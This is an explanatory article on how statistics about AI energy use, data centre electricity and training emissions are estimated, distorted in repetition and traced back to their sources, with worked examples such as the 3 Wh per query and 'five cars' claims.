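# How unreliable statistics about AI compute and energy spread and distort forecasts

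## The numbers, their units and how they change in repetition

Statistics about the resources used for artificial intelligence (AI) are of four main kinds. Electricity per query is the energy a chatbot uses to answer one request, measured in watt-hours (Wh). Total data centre electricity is the energy that buildings full of servers use in a year, in one country or worldwide, measured in terawatt-hours (TWh, a trillion watt-hours each). Chip counts cover the specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that a company makes or a country owns. Researcher counts cover the people who work on AI in a country or a firm. Some of these figures come from primary data (meter readings, company filings or official counts). Most are estimates that analysts calculated from assumptions, and people who repeat the estimates seldom state those assumptions.

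People use the per-query figure to see how much energy their own use takes, and firms use it to add AI to their emissions accounts. More money depends on the totals, which utilities use to size grid connections, regulators to set tariffs and investors to model demand. *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (Voltgrid News, 2026) notes that all of them work from estimates. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) gives the US Congress a baseline of 176 TWh, or 4.4% of national electricity in 2023, which comes from a model at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. People use chip counts in power forecasts and in disputes over export controls, and researcher counts in disputes over visas and research funding. Some laws attach duties to AI models whose training took more than a certain number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), as estimated.

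Senator Warren's office (2026) points out that utilities pay for new lines and plants upfront and recover the cost by raising prices for everyone in the region. Households can therefore end up paying for a forecast that was too high. If the forecast was too low, the region runs short of power.

### Power, energy and the size of a site

Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy, and energy is power multiplied by time. A heater that draws 1,000 watts uses 1,000 watt-hours (Wh) in an hour. Gigawatts (GW) therefore measure a data centre's size, and terawatt-hours (TWh) measure the electricity it uses over time. A year has 8,760 hours, so a constant load of 1 GW uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 TWh, a year.

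Real loads vary, so a site's energy use also depends on its load factor, which is its average power over some period divided by its maximum. A site with a maximum of 1 GW uses 7.9 TWh a year at a load factor of 90% and 5.3 TWh at 60%. Multiplying gigawatts by 8.76 overstates energy use by two thirds in the 60% case.

The right load factor for data centres seems to be around 80%. *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025), a report from the consultancy Grid Strategies, cites figures from two utilities. Dominion Virginia reported 82% for its large data centres in 2024, and Duke Energy plans on 80% for new large customers. Wilson, Meyer and colleagues suspect that some other forecasts use values as high as 100%, which they call unrealistic. Using 100% instead of 82% adds about 1.6 TWh a year for every gigawatt.

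"Maximum" can refer to three different quantities. A server's rated power is the most it can draw. A data centre's nameplate capacity is the load of computing equipment the building is designed for. The grid connection is larger again, because the developer asks the utility for enough power to cover cooling and a design margin. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), the latest version of the Berkeley model, estimates that average use of those connections is about 50%, but notes that the evidence for this share is thin. Its central forecast is that US data centres will use 649 TWh in 2030. Dividing by 8.76 gives an average draw of 74 GW, which at 50% use corresponds to 148 GW of connections. Multiplying 148 GW by 8.76, as if the connections were always fully used, gives almost 1,300 TWh, twice the forecast.

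The 50% and Dominion's 82% can both be right because they have different denominators. A site with a 100 MW connection that averages 50 MW and peaks at 61 MW uses 50% of its connection on average, and its load factor, which is average load divided by peak load, is 82%.

Energy use can also change while the power capacity needed stays the same. In one Berkeley scenario, the servers that answer users' requests are used more heavily and draw more power when idle. This raises consumption in 2030 from 649 to 782 TWh, but the required grid connections stay at 148 GW because the installed equipment is the same.

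Cooling and power conversion also use energy. Engineers measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy used by the whole building divided by the energy used by the computing equipment. According to Mytton's *How much energy do data centers use?*, the industry average is 1.5, while Google reports 1.08 for its US sites. If the servers draw 100 MW, the building draws 150 MW at the first ratio and 108 MW at the second. PUE is a poor measure of progress, though, because it falls when the servers get busier even if nothing in the building has become more efficient.

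### Boundaries and units of work

A figure's boundary is what it includes and leaves out, such as cooling. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of 134 published estimates of the energy that AI uses per task, records five components for each: the AI chips, the processors and memory around them, idle reserve machines, cooling and other building loads, and hardware manufacture. Google measured 0.24 Wh for the median text request to its Gemini apps, but 0.10 Wh when counting only the active chips. Published figures for a single chatbot answer differ by two orders of magnitude. Bahi attributes most of the spread to boundaries and to the unit of work, since a short reply and a long chain of reasoning both count as "a query".

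Bahi also relates the energy used per answer to demand on the grid. If a billion people each use 24 Wh a day, their average draw is 1 GW. At the database's reference value of 0.34 Wh for a short answer, each person would have to ask about 70 questions a day to use that much. At its value of 150 Wh for one task handed to a coding agent, the average draw would reach 1 GW if about one person in six handed over one task a day.

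Chip counts also depend on the unit. The Berkeley model treats Nvidia's NVL72, a cabinet of 72 GPUs, as 18 servers, so the same purchase can be counted as 1 cabinet, 18 servers or 72 GPUs. The model's shipment figures are also estimates. Analysts at IDC, a market research firm, divide projected chip revenue by an assumed average price, and they count future high-end GPUs in equivalents of one Nvidia product, the B300. Recent forecasts of chip shipments in 2030 are up to 50% lower than earlier ones, although projected revenue rose. Smith and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the change in unit. Counts of researchers likewise depend on whether a researcher is defined by a doctorate, a job title or a published paper.

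### Why estimates fill the gap

Most countries' electricity statistics have no category for data centres. In the United States, the Energy Information Administration (EIA) classes standalone data centres as "other buildings" in its work on commercial buildings. It tried to separate them in a pilot study of 50 buildings and concluded in *2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results* (2021) that it would need a good list of sites and the industry's cooperation. In March 2026 the EIA (2026) began new voluntary pilots, for which it had identified 196 companies in three regions. On 27 November it proposed an annual survey of every data centre designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment, which would have about 1,400 respondents. According to Voltgrid News, the EIA states in its notice that no source comprehensively measures data centres' energy use. The agency plans to start the survey in 2027 and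 publish only aggregates, so outsiders will still be unable to check the figures for individual sites. The notice does not specify whether companies must answer, although the EIA told two senators in the spring that its national survey would be mandatory.

*Public data on data centre energy use* (Brocklehurst, 2024) reviewed the schemes that publish energy data for buildings and found one national scheme with figures, France's, which covered 159 sites that used 1.9 TWh in 2021. The International Energy Agency (IEA) says in its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, in a passage reprinted by REGlobal, that even current consumption is substantially uncertain. AI's share of the total is harder still to establish. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) gives two of the IEA's reasons: AI tasks are increasingly difficult to distinguish from other computing, and there is not enough data on the energy that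 each kind of work uses. The IEA also says that there are no comprehensive statistics on AI usage.

The companies could supply much of this data but mostly do not. In *Misinformation by Omission*, Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) classified 754 notable AI models released between 2010 and the first quarter of 2025 by what their developers had made public. They counted disclosure as direct if the developer reported energy use or emissions, and as indirect if it released the model itself or the amount of computing used in training, from which outsiders could make an estimate. Direct disclosure peaked in 2022, at 10% of that year's models, then fell as commercial models became more common. By early 2025 most new models came with no disclosure of either kind. The 10% figure overstates the share of models with metered energy data, because it includes developers who calculated their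 energy use from hardware specifications.

The same team looked at which models people use. OpenRouter, a platform through which software developers reach many companies' models, publishes its traffic in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. In May 2025, 84% of the tokens went through models with no disclosure, 14% through models with indirect disclosure and 2% through models with direct disclosure. These are shares of one platform's traffic in one month, so they do not support a claim about "84% of AI use". OpenRouter does not carry conversations in ChatGPT's own app, for example.

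### Seven ways a number changes

Mistaking one platform's traffic for all AI use is one of the most common ways people change a statistic when they repeat it. The table lists seven such changes, with invented examples.

| Change | First statement | After repetition |
|---|---|---|
| It loses its range | "The region's data centres use 20 to 50 TWh a year." | "They use 35 TWh a year." |
| It loses its date | "In 2022, generating an image took 5 Wh." | "Generating an image takes 5 Wh." |
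| It loses its condition | "The county will need 2 GW if all five proposed sites open." | "The county will need 2 GW." |
| Its unit changes | "The campus has an 800 MW connection." | "The campus uses 800 MWh a year." |
| Its denominator changes | "Data centres make up 40% of the growth in demand." | "Data centres make up 40% of demand." |
| An upper bound becomes the expectation | "If every chip ran at full power, they would use 60 TWh." | "Analysts expect 60 TWh." |
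| Repetition passes for confirmation | One blog post puts a firm's output at 300,000 chips. | "Four reports agree on 300,000 chips"; all four cite the post. |

Jonathan Koomey has studied the electricity use of computers for decades. In *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts* (Koomey 2026), a guide for regulators written with four colleagues, he warns of a well-documented tendency to overestimate the energy that information technology uses, and advises against citing "amazing factoids" without independent analysis. But a figure repeated without its conditions can mislead in both directions. One example is the claim that training an AI model emits as much carbon dioxide as five cars in their lifetimes. Luccioni and colleagues trace it to a 2019 estimate of 284 tonnes, from a study led by one of them, Emma Strubell. That estimate covered an automated search through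 many possible model designs, on an average US electricity mix. The same study put one ordinary training run at under 12 kilograms. A Twitter post with the larger figure spread widely, news outlets picked it up, and people began to use "five cars" for training in general. The figure was far too high for most models, but it is far too low for the largest recent ones. Meta reports 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 family, about 40 times as much.

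A change in denominator is hard to spot because both percentages may be correct. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres took 4.7% of all US electricity in 2024. The EIA estimates that servers alone took 7% of the commercial sector's electricity in 2025. The second percentage is larger mainly because its denominator excludes homes and factories, so anyone who read the two as a trend would see a jump that did not occur.

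The way a report presents an upper bound can lead others to misuse it. The Berkeley team's 2024 report gave a range for 2028 of 6.7% to 12.0% of US electricity, with no central value. The top of the range assumed every uncertain factor would turn out high, and the bottom assumed every one would turn out low. Anyone who wanted one number had to pick an extreme or invent a midpoint. The 2026 update adds a central forecast, which for 2028 falls in the middle of the old range.

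In a citation loop, several sources seem to confirm one another but all rest on one original statement. The figure of 3 Wh for a ChatGPT request spread this way. Loops are hard to detect when the original is private or lost. In 2022, Mytton and Ashtine examined 258 estimates of data centre energy from 46 publications, along with the 676 sources behind them. They found heavy reliance on private data from two companies, IDC (43%) and the network equipment maker Cisco (30%). Web links were broken for 11% of the sources, and citations for another 10% were too vague to follow.

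Studies that don't cite each other can still share an input, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. A single modelling study supplies 91 of the 134 estimates in Bahi's database, and nine of the ten estimates behind the database's reference value for a reasoning answer. Bahi acknowledges this and warns that the value depends on that study's assumptions.

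## Tracing a number to its first statement

Tracing a number means opening the source its publisher cites, then whatever that source cites, and so on until there is nothing further to open. Each step includes copying the exact wording, with its date, unit and conditions, and comparing it with the wording at the previous step. The trace ends at a measurement, a calculation or a remark. For a measurement, the next step is to check what it covered. Each input to a calculation needs its own trace. A remark is evidence only of what one person believed at the time. If a link is dead or a report is private, the trace has failed, and outsiders cannot tell whether the number is right.

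Authors often leave references out of a summary, so it is worth looking for them in the body of the report. Redoing the arithmetic also helps wherever the inputs are public.

### Ten times the energy of a Google search

Readers typically met the claim that asking a chatbot a question uses up to ten times as much energy as an internet search in articles like *Power grab* (2024), from the Malaysian newspaper The Star. The article cites recent reports by the bank Goldman Sachs and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit that works with electricity companies. EPRI's figures were 2.9 Wh for a ChatGPT request and 0.3 Wh for a Google search.

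The summary of EPRI's *Powering Intelligence* (2024) gives the two figures without a source. Fourteen pages later, the report repeats them and cites a single article, Alex de Vries's *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence* (2023), a four-page commentary in the journal *Joule*. De Vries calculated the figure of about 3 Wh rather than measuring it, once from a remark about cost and once from an estimate of ChatGPT's servers.

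In February 2023, John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. De Vries took Google's figure of 0.3 Wh for a search and multiplied it by ten. But the Reuters story, which Inquirer Business (2023) reprinted, is about money throughout. Hennessy added that fine-tuning would quickly reduce the expense and said the problem would last a couple of years at worst. The phrase "10 times more" is the reporters' paraphrase, although Luccioni and colleagues later printed it as Hennessy's own words.

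The ratio of two costs equals the ratio of the energy used only if electricity makes up the same share of both costs. That share was small for chatbots. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, priced a GPU at $1 an hour in early 2023. Servers at the time used at most about 0.8 kWh per GPU each hour, which would cost 8 cents at 10 cents per kWh. Reuters did not report electricity's share of the cost of a search.

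The tenfold cost ratio was also uncertain. In the same Reuters story, Morgan Stanley put the cost of a Google search at about a fifth of a cent, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put a ChatGPT conversation at a couple of cents or more, which gives a ratio of ten or higher. SemiAnalysis estimated 0.36 cents for a single ChatGPT query, less than twice Morgan Stanley's figure for a search. The ratio depends heavily on whether an "exchange" means one question or a whole conversation.

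The figure of 0.3 Wh for a search comes from a blog post in which Google (2009) rebutted a claim that a typical search takes half the energy of boiling a kettle and produces 7 grams of carbon dioxide. The figure is an average that includes work done beforehand, such as building the search index. Google did not explain how it calculated the figure, and it had an interest in a low one. The figure was 14 years old when de Vries used it. Gilbert (2025) notes in *Is ChatGPT bad for the environment?* that a search today could take more energy, because Google now adds AI-generated answers to its results, or less, because chips and data centres have become more efficient.

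The 3 Wh figure also can't be used as evidence that ChatGPT uses ten times the energy of a search, because it was calculated by multiplying 0.3 Wh per search by the factor of ten in Hennessy's remark.

De Vries's server-based estimate of the energy ChatGPT uses per response starts with Patel and Ahmad's *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption* (2023), a SemiAnalysis newsletter. Patel and Ahmad assumed that 13 million daily users each received 15 responses, or 195 million responses a day, and calculated that OpenAI would need 3,617 servers. De Vries multiplied the number of servers by their maximum power of 6.5 kW and by 24 hours, which gives 564 MWh a day, then divided by 195 million to get 2.9 Wh per response. He wrote "at most" 2.9 Wh because servers rarely run at full power all day.

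Luccioni and colleagues mention only the Hennessy calculation when they trace the 3 Wh, which makes the figure look less well supported than it was. But the server calculation also rests on assumptions, which Patel and Ahmad listed and asked readers to challenge. In February 2025 the research group Epoch AI did so and found that the most important assumption was the length of an answer. Patel and Ahmad had assumed 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words, but the average response in a large collection of real chatbot conversations was 261 tokens. If energy use is proportional to answer length, that correction alone lowers the estimate from 2.9 Wh to about 0.4 Wh, close to the 0.3 Wh that Epoch AI estimated for a newer model.

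Redoing the arithmetic reveals another error, which went into the industry literature. De Vries also estimated that a Google search would use 6.9 to 8.9 Wh if Google put a ChatGPT-like model behind every search, and EPRI repeated the range. The 8.9 Wh comes from the same SemiAnalysis model. Patel and Ahmad calculated that Google would need 512,821 servers, which would use 80 GWh a day at full power. De Vries divided the 80 GWh by 9 billion searches a day, but Patel and Ahmad had sized the servers for 320,000 searches a second, or 27.6 billion a day. Dividing by their count gives 2.9 Wh, which matches the ChatGPT figure because both come from the same model.

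The mismatch also affects the annual total. De Vries's worst case was that Google's AI could use 29.2 TWh a year, about as much as Ireland. That total corresponds to 27.6 billion searches a day. For 9 billion, it would be 9.5 TWh. The IEA's *Electricity 2024* used the 9 billion figure and put the additional demand at almost 10 TWh, as S&P Global reported.

 

S&P Global's account also shows a smaller error by the IEA, which called the whole amount additional even though the searches being replaced already use 0.3 Wh each. Subtracting the energy those searches use leaves 8.5 TWh. De Vries thought his worst case unlikely, and Patel and Ahmad wrote that it would never happen.

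As the 2.9 Wh figure spread, writers credited it to whichever organisation they had read. The Public's Radio's *AI brings soaring emissions for Google and Microsoft*, an NPR story, credits the tenfold comparison to Goldman Sachs. heise online's *ChatGPT's power consumption* credits it to a study by BestBrokers, a website that compares brokers. Gilbert credits EPRI. Someone who collected these articles and the IEA's report could count four sources for one claim. The figures almost certainly share one origin, since independent estimates of something this uncertain would hardly all come to exactly 2.9 and 0.3. By this stage, the claim had lost both "at most" and the early-2023 date.

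To measure how common the figure had become by April 2025, Luccioni and colleagues searched Google News for "ChatGPT energy consumption" and classified 100 of the resulting articles. Of these, 53 included the 3 Wh figure or the tenfold comparison. Another 22 included some other precise figure for ChatGPT queries, often expressed as the energy use of households or light bulbs, which the team suspects also derives from the 3 Wh figure. The team describes all 75 as passing on estimates without mentioning uncertainty or citing sources. Eleven articles gave totals for data centres instead, eight were about other topics, and only five contained calls for caution or transparency. The single search phrase favours articles about this question, so the percentages do not describe reporting on AI in general.

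### Five cars

The 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide behind the "five cars" claim described one automated search through model designs, and the estimate was far too high even for that search. A team made up mostly of Google researchers, led by David Patterson, published the correction in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021). The blogger Andy Masley, who argues that public alarm about data centres is mostly unfounded, summarises the three mistaken assumptions that they found:

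- Strubell's team assumed that Google had trained every candidate model at full size. Google had run the search on a small, cheap version of the task and scaled up only the winner.
- They assumed ordinary graphics cards, whereas Google had used its own specialised chips.
- They assumed an average commercial data centre, with about 60% extra electricity for cooling and other overhead. Google's data centres needed closer to 10%.

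Together these errors made the estimate roughly 90 times too high. The overhead accounts for only a factor of about 1.5 (1.6 divided by 1.1), so nearly all of the error came from the size of the candidates and the choice of chips. Dividing 284 tonnes by 90 leaves about 3 tonnes, or around 6% of one car's lifetime emissions. Google had an interest in a low number, but it also knew which chips and buildings it had used, while outsiders had to use industry averages.

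The original claim kept spreading after the correction. In August 2023, *Power Consumption Trends from Increased AI and Data Center Utilization* (Aljbour, 2023), a brief for EPRI, gave the five cars as the footprint of "a single NLP AI model" (NLP, natural language processing, is the branch of AI that deals with text). The brief described a search through many designs as one model and omitted the assumption of average US electricity. Nine of the 100 news articles in the 2025 audit still carried the claim. Masley counts 2,730 citations of the original study and 1,613 of the correction, a fair number for a paper published two years later, but he finds that the press barely covered the correction.

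Converting such a number into another unit makes it harder to trace. Masley points to a *Nature* article that turned the 284 tonnes into 125 round trips between New York and Beijing. Each trip represents one passenger's share of the emissions, but a reader could easily think it means the whole aircraft's. Anyone who wants to check the comparison has to convert the trips back to tonnes before finding the study behind it.

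For large language models, on the other hand, five cars is often too low an estimate, and not only for Meta's Llama 3 family. Luccioni and colleagues list emissions of 552 tonnes for GPT-3, the 2020 model from which OpenAI developed ChatGPT, and 1,248 tonnes for Google's Gemma 2 models. But emissions vary too much between models for any single number of cars to represent training an AI model. BLOOM, an open model about the same size as GPT-3, comes to only 30 tonnes. It used 40% as much electricity as GPT-3 and caused about 5% of the emissions, mainly because its developers trained it on France's low-carbon grid.

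Luccioni and colleagues give a sound explanation of how people misread the five-cars figure. They do not mention the 90-fold correction there, though they cite Patterson's paper elsewhere and Strubell is one of the four authors. A reader who stopped at their account would still believe that the search had emitted 284 tonnes, so it is worth checking later work that cites a source as well as tracing the number back.

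### An estimate in AI's favour

Unsupported numbers also make AI look better than the evidence justifies. Companies and journalists often repeat that AI could cut global greenhouse gas emissions by up to 10%. Luccioni and colleagues traced this claim to a 2021 report in which the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) wrote that AI "could mitigate 5 to 10% of global greenhouse gas emissions by 2030". BCG introduced the claim with "research shows" but cited only its experience with clients and published no calculation.

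BCG repeated the range in a 2023 report that Google had commissioned. The report described more projects in which AI might save energy, but again did not show how savings on individual projects add up to a share of the world's emissions. Research papers and the press took the figure from this report, often leaving out the lower end of the range. One headline credited it to "Google" and another to a "study".

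Under the procedure above, the trace ends at a remark. To turn it into an estimate, BCG would have to state what emissions would have been without AI and account for the extra consumption when a process becomes cheaper. Standards for calculating avoided emissions already require both. BCG would also have to say who would adopt the technology, since many of the cuts depend on political and social changes that software cannot bring about. The published reports give no reason to prefer 5–10% over 1% or 15%, though this does not prove that the true figure is below 5%.

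### Audits of whole literatures

Researchers have also traced citations across entire fields. In *Sources of data center energy estimates*, Mytton and Ashtine reviewed English-language publications from 2007 to 2021 that contained an original calculation of the electricity used by all data centres in a region or worldwide. They excluded those that only restated someone else's figure, which left 46. They listed each publication's key sources under five headings (servers, storage, networks, buildings and market data) and recorded what kind of source each was and whether they could find it. The 676 "sources" in their summary are links between a publication and a source under one of these headings.

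Only 31% of the sources were peer-reviewed, and 38% were reports, some of them self-published. About 17% had no year of publication. Many were old for such a fast-changing technology, with 22% dating from 2010 or earlier and 65% from 2015 or earlier. Estimates of worldwide consumption in a given year differed by a factor of about ten, even after Mytton and Ashtine left the five highest off their chart. The highest was 8,253 TWh for 2030.

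The paper's summary combines percentages with different denominators in one sentence, giving the reliance on IDC (43%) and Cisco (30%) alongside the 11% of sources with broken links. The 11% is a share of the sources, but the IDC and Cisco figures are shares of the publications. According to the body of the paper, 20 of the 46 publications cited IDC and 14 cited Cisco, some of them citing both. Someone who read only the summary would naturally conclude that 43% of the sources came from IDC.

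Mytton and Ashtine looked only at the sources each publication cites directly. Following every link takes much more work, but the neurologist Steven Greenberg did it for one biomedical claim in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (*BMJ*, 2009). The claim was that beta amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, is also produced in the muscles of patients with inclusion body myositis and injures those muscles. He collected the 242 papers in the PubMed database that addressed the claim and mapped the 675 citations between them that concerned it.

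Greenberg found 220,553 paths of supporting citations through this network. The number is so high because each new review that cites older ones adds all the paths that run through them, but no data. Few of the papers contained relevant experiments. Among those that did, four with supporting data received 94% of the citations, while six whose data weakened or contradicted the claim received 6%. Greenberg called this citation bias. He also described amplification, in which papers without data spread the claim, and invention, in which authors turn a hypothesis into a fact merely by citing it. He found the same patterns in grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health.

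The history of the 3 Wh figure includes both amplification and invention. EPRI and the IEA repeated the figure without adding measurements, and "at most 2.9 Wh" became "2.9 Wh" between one publication and the next. Citation bias is harder to establish in this case because it requires a full map of the citation network, including papers that nobody cites.

### Chatbots as sources

People now also ask chatbots how much energy chatbots use, and publish the answers. *Digging Deeper* (2026), by the environmental research group Global Footprint Network, explains how the group estimated the electricity used for its own AI-assisted studies. The group generated estimates with several language models, then doubled them to allow for training. It also printed a chatbot's long answer when asked why de Vries's figure was so much higher than the chatbots' estimates.

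Much of the chatbot's answer is accurate. It correctly described de Vries's division of 564 MWh by 195 million requests, and the assumption about long responses. It also relied on a real and recent *Joule* paper, *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, by Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft, which supplies OpenAI with computing. But the chatbot recommended a range of 0.3 to 0.7 Wh for an ordinary query, and the upper end matches none of the figures it listed for such queries. It then calculated monthly totals from that range.

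A chatbot has no access to the meter in the data centre that runs it. Its answer combines what other people have published, so agreement with published estimates does not confirm them. Global Footprint Network nevertheless concluded that a chatbot's answer generally supported the organisation's estimates, which had also come from chatbots.

The doubling for training has no source either. It is correct only if training uses as much energy as answering questions. De Vries cites a Google report that 60% of its AI energy between 2019 and 2021 went to answering, which would imply multiplying by 1.7 instead of 2. He warns that there is little evidence on how the ratio varies.

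The group disclosed its method, warned that the chatbots' estimates might be too low, and asked readers for corrections. Because it printed the full answer, readers can use that answer to find the sources and check each one.

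## Checking what an energy-per-query figure covers

Three figures from 2025 put the energy used for a typical chatbot answer at about 0.3 Wh, a tenth of the earlier 3 Wh estimate. Epoch AI calculated one as an outsider, OpenAI's chief executive stated another without explaining the method, and Google measured the third on its own machines. The figures aren't interchangeable because they cover different work and equipment, and none applies to processing a long document or running a coding agent.

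### Short text answers

Epoch AI first estimated how much arithmetic an answer from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, would take. It then estimated how much electricity a chip would use to do that arithmetic. OpenAI had not published the inputs, so the group had to assume them:

- Generating one token takes about two FLOP for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) that is active. GPT-4o has 100 billion active parameters, a quarter of 400 billion, which is the top of the group's range for the model's size.
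- An answer has 500 tokens, or about 400 words. It therefore takes 100 trillion FLOP.
- Nvidia's H100 chip can do 989 trillion FLOP a second, so at full speed it would need a tenth of a second. In practice it reaches 10% of full speed and needs one second.
- An H100 draws up to 1,500 W, including its share of the server and the building. On average it draws 70% of that, or 1,050 W.

One second at 1,050 W is 0.29 Wh. The result is proportional to the model's size and the length of the answer, and inversely proportional to the utilisation rate, for which 10% is a rough guess. Epoch AI checked that rate against market prices. Renting H100s that ran at full speed would cost about 22 cents per million tokens from Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that many companies host, but those companies charged $3.50 on average. If competition keeps their profits small, their chips must run at a tenth of full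 speed or less. Epoch AI chose high values for size and length so that 0.3 Wh would, if anything, be too high, but it acknowledges that other assumptions give anything from 0.1 to 4 Wh.

In June 2025 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that "the average query uses about 0.34 watt-hours" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He did not explain whether "average" meant the mean, which models he counted or whether the figure covered cooling, and the number may not be a measurement.

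Two months later, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues at Google (2025) published *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*. They metered the machines behind the Gemini app and divided the energy used by the number of prompts. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh of this, the processors and memory around them 0.06 Wh, idle reserve machines 0.02 Wh, and cooling and power conversion 0.02 Wh. The figure leaves out training, data storage, users' own devices and networks outside Google.

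Under the narrower method of many earlier studies, the same prompt takes 0.10 Wh. Counting only the AI chips lowers the figure from 0.24 to 0.14 Wh, and sampling only the tenth of data centres that use the least energy per prompt lowers it to 0.10 Wh. People who quote 0.10 Wh as the "chips only" figure leave out the sampling restriction.

Elsworth and colleagues also report that Gemini's median energy per query fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, mostly because of more efficient models. That implies a median of about 8 Wh in May 2024, so the 3 Wh estimate, which most later writers treat as far too high, would have been too low for Gemini at that date. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper from the carbon-accounting company Watershed, misreports the fall in energy as 47-fold, which is Google's figure for the fall in emissions from electricity.

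The French company Mistral published a life-cycle assessment of its Mistral Large 2 model in July 2025. According to Elsworth and colleagues, it estimates that a 400-token answer emits 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and uses 45 millilitres of water. The assessment gives no energy figure per answer, and outsiders can't derive one. If all the emissions came from electricity at 345 grams per kWh, the 2024 average for the grids that supply Google, the answer would take 3.3 Wh. At 57 grams per kWh, a value for French electricity, it would take 20 Wh.

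Emissions figures also depend on whether they credit the company for buying clean power. Google's figure of 0.03 grams per prompt includes that credit. Without it, the electricity alone would account for 0.08 grams.

Oviedo and colleagues estimated that large open models run under commercial conditions use a median of 0.31 Wh for answers of about 300 tokens, with half of all answers between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. Epoch AI's July 2026 guide, *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), gave 0.6 Wh for a free chatbot's reply to a 100-word message. That is twice Epoch AI's 2025 figure, but it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, so the two figures do not show a trend.

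| Figure | Unit of work | Energy | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, February 2025 | 500-token answer from GPT-4o | 0.3 Wh | Calculated: servers and cooling |
| Altman, June 2025 | "Average query" to ChatGPT | 0.34 Wh | Not stated |
| Elsworth and colleagues, full boundary | Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 Wh | Metered: servers, idle machines, cooling |
| Elsworth and colleagues, narrow boundary | The same prompt | 0.10 Wh | AI chips only, in the most efficient data centres |
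| Mistral, July 2025 | 400-token answer | Not published | Life cycle: 1.14 g of CO2 equivalent, 45 mL of water |
| Oviedo and colleagues | Median answer, about 300 tokens | 0.31 Wh | Modelled: servers and cooling |
| Ostrovsky | Reply to a 100-word message | 0.6 Wh | Estimated: also a share of model development |

Bahi finds that five estimates for default chat services, including most of these, lie between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. Their agreement is good evidence of how much energy short text answers used in 2025, because Epoch AI published its estimate before either company released a figure.

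### Reasoning and long inputs

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and energy use rises roughly in proportion to the number of tokens they write. For answers with a median of 5,000 tokens, Oviedo and colleagues estimate 3.91 Wh per query, 13 times their figure for ordinary chat. They estimate 10.6 Wh for the open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 alone.

A measurement from September 2026 is much higher. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) metered a whole server while it ran Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model. A problem from AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, took 87 Wh with the model's reasoning mode on and 50 Wh with it off. Energy per token was almost the same in both modes, but the model wrote 75% more tokens with reasoning on. The graphics processors used only 55–59% of the server's electricity, so metering only those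 chips would have missed the rest.

Batching accounts for most of the gap between 87 Wh and 3.91 Wh. Commercial services process many users' requests on the same chips at once, whereas this server worked on one problem at a time. When Luo and colleagues sent it 16 chat requests a second, its energy per token fell from 29.8 joules to 0.92. At that energy per token, the same 10,506-token solution would take about 2.7 Wh. The 87 Wh figure is a sound measurement of a machine with one user but a poor guide to a commercial service. Oviedo and colleagues found that earlier estimates that left out batching and similar techniques were 4 to 20 times too high.

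Long inputs take energy to process even when the answer is short. Before it writes anything, a model relates each token of the input to the others, so part of the work grows with the square of the input's length. Epoch AI estimates that a query uses about 2.5 Wh with a 10,000-token input, similar to a long magazine article, and almost 40 Wh with a 100,000-token input, or roughly 200 pages. The servers normally store the result of this processing, so follow-up questions in the same conversation do not repeat it.

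The 40 Wh figure is probably too high for services that handle long documents efficiently. By the same formula, an input of a million tokens would take about 100 times as much energy, or 4 kWh. Google's models have accepted inputs of that length since Gemini 1.5, which suggests that Google has found a method that uses less energy. Epoch AI did not know whether OpenAI had one too.

### Agents

An agent carries out a task in steps, such as opening files, running commands and reading the results. Each step is a separate call to the model, and each call includes the whole history so far. One typed instruction can set off dozens of calls, and a long session can involve hundreds.

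Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, analysed logs of his own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In his median session, he typed five messages and his computer automatically sent another 19 with the results of commands. These 24 calls processed 592,439 tokens.

Couch converted tokens to energy by taking Epoch AI's 40 Wh figure for a very long input and dividing it between input and output according to Anthropic's prices. This gave 41 Wh for the median session and 1,300 Wh for a median working day, when he runs two or three agents at once. Any error in the 40 Wh figure carries over to his results. If he had started from the 2.5 Wh case, the median session would have come to about 21 Wh.

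The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather did a similar calculation in The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (August 2026). Over eight weeks, his 1,138 prompts set off more than 14,000 calls, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. He estimates about 150 Wh per prompt, with a range of 60 to 290 Wh. His median session used about 600 Wh, 15 times as much as Couch's, but processed about 17 times as many tokens, so their estimates of energy per token are close.

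That closeness is weak confirmation, because both estimates rely on the same guess about the energy used by cached tokens. The provider has already processed these tokens, so the model only has to re-read the stored result. Both men assume that a cached token takes a tenth as much energy as a new one, because Anthropic charges a tenth as much for it. About 96% of Hausfather's tokens were cached, and his range comes largely from varying that energy ratio between 1% and 25%.

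An energy estimate can be very uncertain even when usage is logged exactly. *ChemE-as-Code* (2026) describes a project in which agents designed an ammonia plant, with an exact record of 63 sessions and 565 million cached tokens. The energy estimate ranges from 6 to 116 kWh because the provider has not published the energy used per cached token.

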